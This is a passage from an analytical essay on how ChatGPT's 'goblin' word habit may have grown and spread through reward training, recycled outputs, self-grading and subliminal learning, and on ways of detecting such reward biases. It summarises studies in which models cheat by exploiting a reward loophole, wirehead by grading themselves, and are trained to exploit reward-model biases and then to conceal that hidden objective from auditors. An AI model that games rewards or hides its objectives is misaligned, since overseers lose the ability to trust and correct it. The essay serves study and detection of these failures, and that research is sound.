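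After 200 updates, the model cheated in 49.8% of answers under the programmer prompt. It cheated in 41.8% with no system prompt, 54.7% as a helpful assistant, and 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to exploit the reward. The average of these last three rates is about 0.2 points higher than the rate under the programmer prompt, so the habit spread completely. The four rates are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of six to nine points.

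This is closer to OpenAI's case than the goblin experiments are, because the model discovered the habit itself and was rewarded for it under a single prompt. But a programmer prompt is hardly a distinctive persona when every question is about programming, and the loophole was present under all the prompts. A nerdy mentor differs more from the default assistant, and mentioning goblins is not rewarded under the default prompt.

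Experiments with much simpler RL agents also support the role of training history. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained small networks to reach objects in mazes, such as a red cross, and trained some of them in a second stage with a different object. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for colours and shapes that were no longer rewarded. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger, and it learned less about the new feature.

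If language models behave like the agents in mazes, a policy that already produces jokes about gremlins and is then rewarded for playfulness may produce them more often and learn fewer new kinds of joke. The maze agents are weak evidence for this, but the mechanism would help explain why a broad request for playful language led to so many mentions of gremlins.

### Asking for a habit can keep it from spreading

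The Nerdy prompt asked for playful language. In some studies, asking for a trait during training made it rarer afterwards. Two teams developed this technique, called inoculation prompting, at about the same time and published papers with the same main title.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. The model picked up both habits. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" in front of the training examples and left it out after training, the model answered in English but often still used capitals, which the prompt hadn't mentioned.

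Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model as a whole less. The final-layer calculation is consistent with this, since the change in a word's weights contains the factor (1 − p). If the prompt already makes a Spanish word nearly certain, p is close to 1 and the weights barely change.

Training under a persona prompt can also reduce how much a habit appears without the prompt, if the model already associates the persona with the habit. Tan and colleagues first taught a Qwen model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" writes in Spanish, then trained it on capitalised Spanish under one of the two names. "You are Bob" reduced later use of Spanish about as much as a direct instruction did, while "You are Alice" reduced the capitals less reliably.

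The other team, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried the method on a spurious correlation. They trained Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high scores, then tested it on data with the opposite pattern. Stating the correlation in the training prompt recovered most of the accuracy that the model had lost by training on the flawed data. A prompt that attributed the high scores to a different category, such as shoe size, worked much worse.

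Prompts that drew out a trait more strongly before training were generally better at containing it. Wichers and colleagues found correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four settings. A fifth test failed because the model had no instruction training and did not follow the prompts. Small changes in wording can also matter. One prompt told the model to behave as if the user's solution was correct, and it became much less effective when "Behave" was replaced with "Respond".

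A habit learned under one prompt stays in the model and can reappear under another. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), GPT-4.1 learned to write insecure code under a prompt that called it a malicious, evil assistant. Broader misbehaviour didn't show up in the standard tests, but it did under some other system prompts, including a benign one. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt was more likely to bring a habit back if it put the model in a hidden state similar to the one it had been in during training. Similarity in wording predicted this less well. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models, but it fits both the final-layer calculation and the growth of goblins under Quirky.

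Leakage also depends on the contrast between prompts during training. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) replaced the inoculation prompt with neutral prompts in some examples. This reduced the average leakage of the unwanted trait across six set-ups, and using a variety of neutral prompts reduced it further. With a poetic style, however, using one neutral prompt caused more leakage than inoculating every example.

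### Why didn't the Nerdy prompt contain the goblins?

The habit may appear without the persona because the Nerdy prompt asked for playfulness and never mentioned creatures, at least in the parts OpenAI published. Wichers and colleagues found a close parallel when they trained Gemma 2B on conversations in which it praised the user and confirmed a correct sum. The model learned to confirm wrong sums too. Prompts that asked for praise during training made it praise users less afterwards, but it still agreed with their mistakes. Similarly, the Nerdy prompt could have kept ordinary answers from becoming more playful in general without keeping goblins out of them.

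A request for playfulness would still have helped keep the goblin habit from spreading if the model's playful answers had already been full of goblins. Wichers and colleagues saw this kind of side effect when they tried to teach GPT-4.1 mini empathy without playfulness by asking for playful answers during training. The model learned neither trait, because its playful answers were already empathetic.

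OpenAI's figures suggest that the Nerdy prompt by itself led to few mentions of goblins. If OpenAI kept the same wording, the prompt produced only about one fortieth as many mentions in GPT-5.2 as in GPT-5.4, and it would have done little to stop the habit from spreading to responses without the prompt.

Wichers and colleagues offer a formula for this. After training under a prompt, the level of a trait without that prompt changes by

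k × (level that training aims for − level that the prompt already produces).

The factor k is the share of the change from training that carries over to the plain prompt. If the training target is goblins in 40% of answers, only 5 points can carry over when the persona prompt already produces them in 35%, compared with 39 points when it produces them in 1%. In 32 measurements of traits such as brevity, optimism and playfulness, which GPT-4.1 mini rated from 0 to 100, k was consistently close to 1.

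If k were 1 when measured in percentage points, goblin use in ordinary ChatGPT answers in this example would have risen by 39 points, which didn't happen. Wichers and colleagues caution that k depends on the scale. On a logarithmic scale, k = 1 means equal relative growth, which matches OpenAI's training curves, but the finished models give a k of about 0.13 for Default.

RL may also make inoculation harder. Fine-tuning examples contain a fixed amount of a trait, so a prompt can bring out that much in advance and leave the model nothing to learn. But a reward that scores goblin answers higher keeps favouring them until nearly every answer has a goblin or the KL penalty balances the gain. A prompt that brings out more goblins also gives RL more of them to reinforce.

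Both inoculation papers tested only SFT. Zhao and colleagues tried inoculation in their RL experiment, training under a prompt that described the loophole and invited the model to use it. Cheating without a system prompt fell from 41.8% to 23.3%, but the standard deviation over three runs was 17.4 points. Under the prompt that forbade cheating, it fell from 53.6% to 39.1%. Inoculation may have helped, but more than half of the cheating remained in both cases.

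The Nerdy prompt may also have partly confined the habit to that persona. Mentions grew far less under Default than under Nerdy, and the same reward might have raised them equally under both if the prompt had been absent in training. OpenAI could check this by applying the Nerdy reward to answers written without a persona, but it hasn't reported doing so.

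## How does a habit pass from one training round to the next?

GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins even though none of its users could select the Nerdy persona. A new model can inherit a habit like this from an older one in at least five ways, and OpenAI mentions only two of them.

| Route | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|
| The new model starts from the old one's weights | Nothing |
| Old rollouts become SFT examples | A step in its explanation, and it found creature words in GPT-5.5's SFT data |
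| Old outputs enter the preference data | A possibility |
| An older model grades the new one | Nothing |
| One developer's outputs enter another's training data | Nothing |

### Starting from the old weights

A developer can begin a training round with the weights from the last one, so any habit in those weights is present from the start. The new round may then strengthen it. In the earlier calculation, a 52.4% preference multiplied the odds of the favoured version by 2.6 when β was 0.1. Suppose every round applies the same reward and uses the last round's policy as its reference model. If π₀ is the original policy and ∝ means "proportional to", the ideal policies are

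π₁ ∝ π₀ · exp(r/β), π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r/β) = π₀ · exp(2r/β),

and after n rounds π₀ · exp(n·r/β). Three rounds multiply the odds by about 18, which takes a habit from 1% of answers to 15%. A single round with β at 0.033 would do the same. The KL penalty therefore limits how far the policy moves in each round, but not how far it moves in total. If the developer kept π₀ as the reference throughout, the multiplier would stay at 2.6 however many rounds there were.

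This hypothetical case assumes that raters never tire of the word. Juzek and Ward's raters chose the word-rich abstract only 46.6% of the time when the pair involved "nuanced". If the third round's raters disliked the word that much, that round would multiply the odds by 0.26, and the combined multiplier after three rounds would be only about 1.7.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four training rounds with small models to study overoptimisation, in which a policy's score from its reward model keeps rising while its answers get worse. In each round, a policy with 410 million parameters wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, used in place of human raters, picked the better answer in each pair, and a much smaller reward model learned from these picks.

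Repeating the process helped when the policy restarted from its SFT weights each round and the reward model trained on the pairs from every round so far. The small model's scores moved closer to the large model's, although the gains were slight after the third round. When the policy instead continued from its latest weights, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average score from the large model stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting partway between the old and new weights worked better on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

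Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety. After long optimisation, the policy writes much the same answer every time, so RL has few alternatives to reinforce. The goblin habit should be easier to reverse, because at most about one ChatGPT response in 78 mentioned a goblin outside the Nerdy persona. RL with a corrected reward would therefore have plenty of goblin-free answers to reinforce.

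The experiment also treats the large model's preferences as correct. If human raters really like goblins, further rounds of their feedback will train the reward model to match that preference more accurately.

### Does copying old answers make a word more common?

OpenAI describes a five-step feedback loop. Training rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contain a tic, and the tic becomes more common in rollouts. Developers then use rollouts as SFT examples, and the model becomes "even more comfortable producing the tic".

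OpenAI's reward audit and training curves support the steps up to the rollouts reasonably well. The evidence for the SFT step is the examples with creature words that OpenAI found in GPT-5.5's SFT data. OpenAI does not say how many examples it found, how large the data set was or which model wrote the examples. A large data set would contain some mentions of goblins anyway, in answers about folklore or games. OpenAI offers no separate evidence for the final step, which it could test by training the same model with and without those examples.

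The final step also doesn't follow from the one before it, because copying alone doesn't make a word more common. Suppose a policy mentions goblins in a share q of its answers, and a developer trains the next model on N of these answers, chosen at random and with their original prompts. On average, Nq of the examples mention a goblin. SFT teaches the model to match the frequencies in its examples, so the new model's expected rate is

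Nq / N = q.

The count will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(Nq(1 − q)), where N is the number of examples and q is the probability that each one mentions a goblin. If q is one in 1,000 and N is 10,000, about 10 examples will mention a goblin, give or take three. One round could shift the rate up or down by about a third. Over many rounds the word may become more common or die out, but imitation doesn't systematically raise or lower the rate.

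Some common practices make a rare word rarer. If half of the SFT examples come from people who never mention goblins, the rate halves each round and falls to an eighth of its original level after three rounds. Developers may also sample answers at a low "temperature", a setting that makes likely words more likely. When the policy chooses between two words, a temperature of 0.7 cuts a word's probability from 1% to 0.14%, but raises a 60% probability to 64%.

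The tic grows systematically only if something favours the answers that contain it, or if the model learns those answers under a different prompt from the one that produced them.

Developers usually want to recycle their best answers, and the quality filter they use to pick them can accidentally favour answers that mention a goblin. If it keeps 30% of the answers with a goblin and 20% of the others, the odds of a goblin in the SFT data rise by a factor of 1.5. After three such rounds, the odds are 3.4 times as high. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied models that write their own maths questions and train on them. Invalid questions became more common from round to round, and a filter that checked whether the answers were consistent further increased their share of the training data.

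The reward can also reinforce the habit again in the next round of RL. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during RL. The Nerdy reward would have been one such pressure if OpenAI was still using it when it trained GPT-5.5.

### Losing the persona prompt

A developer who reuses one model's answers to train the next may keep the user's question but drop the system prompt that set the persona. The next model then learns to give the persona's answers even when nobody has asked for the persona.

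Suppose that 2.5% of the recycled answers come from a persona that mentions goblins 78 times as often as the other answers do. These are Nerdy's figures in ChatGPT's traffic. If the ordinary rate is 1, the average rate in the SFT data is

0.975 × 1 + 0.025 × 78 ≈ 2.9.

A model trained on these answers without the persona prompt would mention goblins about 2.9 times as often as the old model did in ordinary answers. The overall rate would not change, because the old model's average, with the persona included, was already 2.9 times its rate in ordinary answers. The mentions would have spread from one persona to all answers. If the developer then retired the persona, the new model would still mention goblins as often as the old one did overall before the retirement.

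That would fit GPT-5.5. But OpenAI doesn't say whether it dropped the prompts, and Nerdy's share of the recycled answers may have been very different from its share of the traffic. If Nerdy produced 20% of the recycled answers, ordinary mentions would rise about 16-fold. If OpenAI kept the prompts, ordinary mentions would rise only through the kind of transfer described in the previous section.

Repeating the process has a modest effect on the ordinary rate of goblin mentions. If the persona is gone, the next round of copying leaves that rate at 2.9. If the persona survives and still mentions goblins at its old rate of 78, the ordinary rate rises to 4.8 after a second round and 6.6 after a third.

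By the same calculation, recycling was probably not the main cause of the earlier growth. In GPT-5.2, answers under the Nerdy persona mentioned goblins perhaps 3 to 16 times as often as answers under the other settings. Recycling that model's answers in proportion to traffic would have raised ordinary mentions by 5% to 40%, but mentions under the Default persona had risen 60% by GPT-5.4. This test is rough because the recycled rollouts may have come from a later training run in which goblins were already more common.

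Recycling answers can still give RL more goblins to reinforce in a later round. With eight answers to each task, raising the share of answers that mention a goblin from 1% to 2.9% raises the share of tasks with at least one such answer from about 8% to 21%. If OpenAI's feedback loop works, this is probably an important part of it.

### Old answers in new preference data

OpenAI says later training can spread a tic, "especially if" developers reuse the outputs in SFT or preference data. It doesn't say that the goblin answers entered its preference data.

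Losing the persona prompt could do more harm in preference data than in SFT data. Suppose raters choose the nerdier of two answers, and a developer later adds these pairs to a general collection without the Nerdy prompt. The next reward model may learn to score ordinary answers higher when they mention goblins. It would then encourage goblins in every later round of RL, whereas SFT on answers without their prompts raises the rate of goblin mentions once.

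If the prompts stay in place, fresh preference data can also correct a habit. But raters can show what they think of goblins only when exactly one answer in a pair mentions them. If a policy mentions goblins in a share q of its answers, this happens in 2q(1 − q) of its pairs, which is 2% when q is 1%, half when q is 50%, and none when every answer mentions a goblin. Raters therefore have little chance to object to a habit while it is rare, and none once every answer has it.

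Pairs from earlier rounds also preserve the raters' earlier preferences. Wolf and colleagues got the best results by training each reward model on the pairs from every round, but their simulated rater's preferences never changed. With human raters, a reward model trained on pairs from before "delve" became notorious could keep rewarding the word after people had come to dislike it.

### When a model grades its successor

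An older model may score the new policy's answers, or choose between them to produce preference data. If it favours answers that mention goblins, it can pass on the habit even if none of its own mentions of goblins enter the training data.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng describe a bias called self-preference, in which a language model scores its own outputs higher than other outputs that human annotators consider equally good. They also found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 have some ability to recognise their own outputs. In a newer experiment, *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models with different trained characters score the same stories. The judge's character changed the scores, but judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly, which suggests that the bias may be small.

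A persona that raises a judge's scores for every story by the same amount would not affect what a policy learns, because RL depends on differences between the scores for the same prompt. To teach the policy to mention goblins, a judge with a nerdy persona would have to score the answer with goblins higher than the one without them. Garg's result makes that plausible but doesn't test it.

The feedback is tighter when a model grades itself during training. Africa and Ting, in *Does self-evaluation enable wireheading in language models?*, tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks. When the models' own grades determined the reward, the grades rose substantially without matching gains in accuracy. Self-grading can also work well for a time. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a model was rewarded for matching its own majority answer to a reasoning problem. This improved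 both its reasoning and its feedback for the next iteration, but the paper reports a critical limitation in prolonged training. A style has no correct answer for a majority to converge on, so self-grading has less to correct it.

In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had Qwen3.5-2B answer 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself, 16 times each. After each answer, the model gave itself a reward from 0 to 9 without any criteria. In 30 runs, when asking for a grade, Zhong told the model that it was being trained and could use the chance to shape itself. In another 30, Zhong asked only what reward the answer deserved.

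All 60 runs started from the same weights and used the same prompts in the same order, but the resulting models wrote in somewhat different styles. One produced blissful text, one sounded like a Party loyalist, and one produced a word salad full of hyphens. Another learned to call its own answer "complete and well-structured" and worth "a full Band 10/10". The untrained model had always identified itself as Qwen3.5, but some trained versions identified themselves as Llama-3 or the Guardian Angel of China.

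Where runs used the same request for a grade, these differences probably came from chance in the sampling of answers and grades. The training algorithm compares the 16 grades for each prompt with one another, so an accidental difference can become a reward. That reward changes the model, which then gives the next grades. The first grades contained little information. When asked to grade its own answers in a test before training, the model named a single number in only 71 of 248 replies, and 42 of those were nines.

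Zhong calls this "mostly a toy project" and did not test most of the design choices separately. Many of the trained models also answered "yes" to almost any question, which makes their claims to have feelings harder to interpret. None of the 60 runs used a fixed grader, so it is unclear how much of the divergence comes from the grader changing along with the policy. The experiment covers self-grading within one training run, not a model grading its successor. Still, it suggests that a vague reward can turn accidents into lasting habits. If so, there may be no deep reason why ChatGPT's habit involved goblins rather than badgers.

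### Habits in data that never mention them

Removing every mention of goblins from the recycled answers may not remove the habit completely. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pass on a preference through data that doesn't mention it, which they called subliminal learning. In the method described by Nief, Fu and colleagues in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers tell a "teacher" model in its system prompt that it loves cats, then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest without the cat prompt. The student sometimes becomes more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

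Cloud and colleagues found no such effect between models that started from different random weights, and proposed that the effect requires a shared base model. According to their theory, if the teacher and student start from the same weights, training the student to match the teacher's outputs also moves the student's weights in the teacher's direction.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a shared base model helps a great deal but isn't necessary. They trained small student models on number sequences from teachers that favoured a particular animal, and compared them with controls trained on numbers from unbiased teachers. The table gives the share of students that favoured the teacher's animal more than any control did, and the median gain in the animal's probability among those students.

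| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia models with the same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia models with different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| A Pythia model and an OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required so much training that the student became worse at modelling language, which a developer would presumably notice.

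Tang and colleagues also tested a method in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for every next token. Sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage, and a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The training text never contained the word "bear", but the teacher's probabilities could still favour it. A related test used only the teacher's most likely tokens, and the effect fell sharply when the training loss excluded 43 tokens that were spellings of ten animals' names. A developer who trains a new model this way could pass on a preference for "goblin" through text that never contains the word.

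The transfer of a habit through number sequences is fragile. Nief and colleagues found it when they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, but not when they trained all of the model's weights. Tang and colleagues produced it by training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so the effect does not always require LoRA. It can also depend on the system prompt. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments with Qwen, a student model named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with an empty system prompt. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

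GPT-5.5's habit can be explained without subliminal learning, because its SFT data contained the word itself. The student models also show their preference mainly when someone asks about favourite animals. Tang and colleagues found a much weaker effect in unrelated contexts such as arithmetic, whereas ChatGPT brought up goblins in unrelated contexts. Subliminal learning is more relevant to what might survive after a developer filters out the word.

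### From one developer to another

Word habits can pass from one developer's models to another's through ordinary text. Most of the SFT examples for Tülu 3 came from other language models, so Tülu 3 could have learned their word habits by imitation. Filtering the text may not fully prevent this. Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, by Draganov and colleagues and by Aden-Ali and colleagues, in which preferences passed between model families through filtered natural-language text.

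Whole personas may spread too. The post *selection pressures on lm personas* claims that "Sydney", the notorious persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, is "very much present" in Meta's Llama models, where users try to bring it out. This evidence is anecdotal, and a model trained on text about Sydney may just be good at imitating it. The post argues that characters who attract attention appear more often in later training data, which makes them more likely to appear again. If so, the publicity about ChatGPT's goblins in April 2026 may have added many mentions of goblins to future training data.

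## How can such a correlation be found?

OpenAI found the goblin reward because a safety researcher had already noticed the word. An investigator who suspects a particular word needs only a text search and access to the training scores. Otherwise, the investigator has to search the whole vocabulary or have a language model propose candidates, and both methods can miss a rare word.

### Testing a suspect word

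The most direct test is to compare the reward model's scores for answers to the same task with and without the word. OpenAI did this with answers that the policy had already written, so the goblin answers may also have been funnier. Writing pairs of similar answers specifically for the test reduces this problem. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini wrote two similar answers to each of 1,000 prompts, one with the keyword "AI" and one without. The reward model being tested gave the "AI" answers an average score of 5.84 and the others 5.23, and scored the "AI" answer higher in 76.9% of pairs.

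Four outside reward models more often gave a higher score to the answer without the keyword. This comparison controls for writing quality, because if the "AI" answers had been better written, the outside models should have scored them higher too.

The average reward gap matters as well as the share of wins. A gap of 0.61 at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the keyword by about 450, according to the formula for the ideal policy. But the comparison shows only which way a reward pushes the policy, so finding out whether the policy actually moved requires examining its answers.

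Splitting usage by persona shows where a habit is concentrated, but in live traffic users also ask different questions under different personas. A developer can remove that difference by sending the same questions under every persona. If the model still mentions goblins most under the Nerdy persona, the cause could be the wording of the prompt or the training that went with it. The developer could tell these apart by sending the same prompts and questions to a copy of the model saved before the persona training.

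A developer can track how often the model uses the word under several prompts during training. If use starts to rise before the persona reward is introduced, that reward didn't start the rise. If use rises afterwards under every prompt, a common cause could still explain it. To test for a common cause without repeating the whole run, the developer could save the model partway through and train two copies further, one with the persona reward and one without.

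### How many answers does it take?

Suppose a word appears in one answer in 10,000 and then becomes 175% more common, as "goblin" did after GPT-5.1. A sample of 100,000 answers from each model would contain the word about 10 times before the rise and 27.5 times after it. The variance of a rare count roughly equals its expected value, so the difference in standard errors is

(27.5 − 10) / √(27.5 + 10) ≈ 2.9.

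Chance alone produces a gap this large about once in 240 tries. That is good evidence if the investigator chose "goblin" in advance. But an investigator who tests 5,000 words should expect about 21 to differ this much by chance. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, each word's p-value has to be below 0.05 / 5,000 = 0.00001, which requires a gap of about 4.4 standard errors. The table shows how many answers are needed from each model for a 50% chance of detecting the rise. Its second row uses the 52% rise that OpenAI measured for "gremlin".

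| Rise from 1 in 10,000 | Testing one suspect word | Testing 5,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| 175% | 47,000 | 240,000 |
| 52% | 360,000 | 1.8 million |

A large developer has this much traffic, so sample size is mainly an obstacle for outsiders. The calculation assumes the answers are independent, but one user's long chat can contain the word "goblin" a dozen times, so it is safer to count conversations than answers.

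A harder problem is that many words change for real but uninteresting reasons. Juzek and Ward found 814 words that Llama's Instruct version used significantly more than its Base version. In live traffic, word use also changes from month to month with the news and the mix of users. Sending the same prompts to both models removes those two causes, but somebody still has to read the list of words and decide which changes matter.

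### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

An investigator can also search the reward model itself for suspect words. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma.

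One Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "love", but "sonder" also ranked near the top. Few investigators would have thought to test this word, which was coined in 2012 for the realisation that strangers have lives as vivid as one's own. "Sonder" also scored well as an answer to what the worst thing ever is, which suggests that its score had little to do with the question. A word that scores well under opposite questions is a good candidate for a lexical tic.

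A Llama-based reward model from the same developer ranked "freedom" first. Christian and colleagues suspected that reward models inherit such preferences from the language models they are built on, but their 2025 evidence was weak. Reward models with the same base ranked tokens more similarly, but most of that effect disappeared when the researchers controlled for the models' leaderboard positions.

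The follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), provides much better evidence. It used 54 versions of the question and a list of words that psychologists had sorted into agency ("success", "skills") and communion ("love", "friends"). Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the underlying language models gave these words, even before any post-training.

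The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preference data. The gap between the two was widest at the start and narrowed early in training, but with 77,000 pairs it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs, and reward models built on Qwen still differed from the other two after that many. Since the data and settings were the same, the difference must come from the base model. A reward model can therefore favour a word that neither the raters nor the written criteria favoured. If OpenAI built its Nerdy reward from a GPT model that already favoured gremlins, the reward could have inherited that preference.

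Christian and colleagues also devised a score for comparing two language models directly. If the first gives a token probability p and the second gives it q, the score is

½(p + q) · (log q − log p).

The logarithms measure the relative change, and the weight in front keeps tokens that neither model would write from dominating the list. In a comparison of small versions of Gemma and Llama, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" nearly the lowest. To test the score, the researchers trained a Gemma model to favour ten words about authority. The score recovered those words better than the alternatives they tried.

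A developer could use the score to compare two releases of one model, but the weighting gives rare words low scores. A token that rises from 0.1% to 0.275% scores 0.0019, while one that rises from 50% to 60% scores 0.1, so a rare word like "goblin" would be far down the list.

Token search has a bigger limitation, which is that it scores each word as a complete answer. A reward model might give "goblin" a low score as an answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, and still score it highly in an explanation of a memory leak. The 2025 paper extended the search to short sequences and found similar patterns, but these still answered the same sort of question. A closer test would fix a whole answer containing "this bug is a classic little ___" and score every word in the gap. This should be feasible for a few dozen sentences, although somebody would have to guess what kind of sentence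 the tic appears in.

### Letting a language model propose the shortcuts

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the guessing. GPT-4o reads examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes recurring surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false, such as a check for more than 300 words. The system repairs faulty code, merges duplicates and counts how often each pattern occurs with each label. It keeps a pattern only if the association is strong, passes a significance test corrected for the number of patterns, and holds up on data set aside for testing.

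They ran these steps on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of chosen and rejected answers for testing reward models. The table shows some of the patterns that remained. An odds ratio of 1 means no association.

| Part of the benchmark | Pattern | Goes with answers that are | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Request for personal information, answered with a refusal phrase | chosen | 161 |
| Maths | "let me help you solve this step by step" | chosen | 22.7 |
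| Focus | More than 300 words | rejected | 6.4 |
| Focus | "In summary," | rejected | 4.9 |
| Ties | Names of Harry Potter houses | chosen | 3.6 |

Ravuru and Srivastava examined only the benchmark's labels and tested no reward model, although they present the results as known biases of reward models. Not all the patterns are spurious. The safety questions are presumably meant to reward refusing to reveal somebody's personal information, and the Harry Potter names reflect the topic of particular questions. The maths phrase looks most like a word habit, though it might only identify a model that wrote many of the correct answers.

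The full method has another stage, which edits a pattern out of an example without changing the correct label and measures how the model's prediction shifts. So far it has been used to test text classifiers. The classifier BERT relied on nine of ten patterns in a collection of sentence pairs, and its successor RoBERTa relied on six. One pattern with an odds ratio of 10 had no clear effect on either, although that test used only 27 edited examples. In film reviews, words such as "excellent" correlated strongly with the label, but removing them while keeping the opinion made almost no difference to the prediction. A strong correlation in preference data is therefore a reason to test whether the reward model uses the pattern.

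This method could easily express "the answer contains 'goblin'" as code, but getting GPT-4o to propose that rule is difficult. GPT-4o is told to look for patterns that recur within a batch, and the search in the main experiments used 5,000 examples. At a rate of one goblin mention per 10,000 answers, those examples would contain an average of 0.5 mentions. But if 5% of Nerdy rollouts mentioned goblins, a batch of 40 would contain two on average. The search should therefore run separately on each persona's answers, where the reward applies and the tic is most common.

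### Looking for features inside the model

Other methods read a model's internal values. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites those values as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers label each feature by looking at the text that activates it. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) apply this method to preference data before training on it. They test which features differ significantly between preferred and rejected answers, and treat each one as a hypothesis about what a model would learn. Applying the method to Dolci, a public preference dataset, led them to find that training on this data made a model's safeguards easier to bypass with prompts.

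They also planted five habits in Llama-3.1-8B, including one called Goblin Weave. They rewrote the SFT answers to 5% of the prompts to show the habit. For another stage of training, they made preference pairs for 5% of the prompts, in which only the chosen answer showed the habit. This was enough to induce every habit. But the experiment tested ways of suppressing habits the researchers already knew about, so it doesn't show that their search would have discovered the goblins.

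These methods can only find correlations that involve the features they keep. *SAFER* (2025) selects the features that differ most between chosen and rejected answers, has GPT-4o rate their relevance to safety, and keeps only the top-rated ones, so it would discard a goblin feature. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) considers a wider range of features, but the examples it reports are broad themes such as ethical considerations or structured analysis.

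Several newer tools look for biases without a fixed list. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for the scores of 50 pairs of answers, filtered them using edited answers, and found six candidate biases, including polished language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. If goblins appeared in 2% of answers, only about two of 50 pairs would have a goblin on one side. *BiasReducer* (2026) learns which attributes a reward model is sensitive to, such as length or confidence, and ranks them for each new data set. *BiasScope* (2026) examines language models used as judges. It edits answers to introduce known biases, has the judge explain its mistakes, and gives the explanations to another model that looks for new biases. This would suit a persona reward from a judging model, but the judge's explanations may not describe what caused its verdict.

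### A model trained on 52 biases

Researchers can test a detection method properly only on a model whose biases they know. In 2025, Anthropic researchers ran an auditing game in which four teams investigated a model whose hidden objective was to exploit the biases of reward models. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a replica of this model, built from Llama 3.3 70B so that others could practise on it.

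They first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films or put populations in brackets after country names. They then used DPO to train the model to favour answers that exploited these biases. The reward was the number of biases that a judging model found in each answer, not the score of a real reward model. They held out five biases and removed any training pair to which one of the five applied.

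After DPO, the model also exploited the held-out biases more often. It had evidently learned something more general than a list of habits, roughly to do whatever reward models score highly. SFT on high-reward answers alone generalised less well. An investigator could therefore compare scores with and without a word and find no difference, even though reward training produced the model's habit of using it.

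This depended on the model having read the documents, which described what reward models supposedly favor. Nothing suggests that GPT-5.4 had read that reward models favor mentions of goblins. Models trained after April 2026 may well have, because OpenAI published it.

The replication also tested whether the model would reveal its objective. At first it did, attributing its habit of giving odds beside percentages to biases in reward models when a user asked about it. After further training to conceal the objective, it almost never revealed it, even when the questioner knew the biases. A model with an ordinary lexical tic hasn't been trained to conceal the cause, but it also has no documents explaining where the tic came from, so its explanation would be a guess.

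Sheshadri and colleagues got a better lead from a sparse autoencoder. Among the 20 features most active at the start of the model's answers, they found one that fired where the model exploited a bias, whether by recommending a film or adding needless decimals. The feature also fired on chemistry and other technical text. The researchers knew what they were looking for, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

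### Were the goblins just easy to see?

Some people argue that OpenAI caught this habit only because it involved a noun, "goblin", that anybody can search for. When a reward changes how a model frames a question or how confident it sounds, there is no particular word to search for, so they think many similar habits have gone unnoticed.

Such biases can be found, so the argument is wrong if it implies otherwise. Fein and colleagues measured overconfidence and sycophancy in strong reward models, and discovered a bias related to the order of answers. *RewardExplainer* found a preference about expressions of uncertainty from 50 pairs. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, even though no particular noun marked it, while the word "gremlin" had been appearing in one blogger's chats for a year before OpenAI counted its uses.

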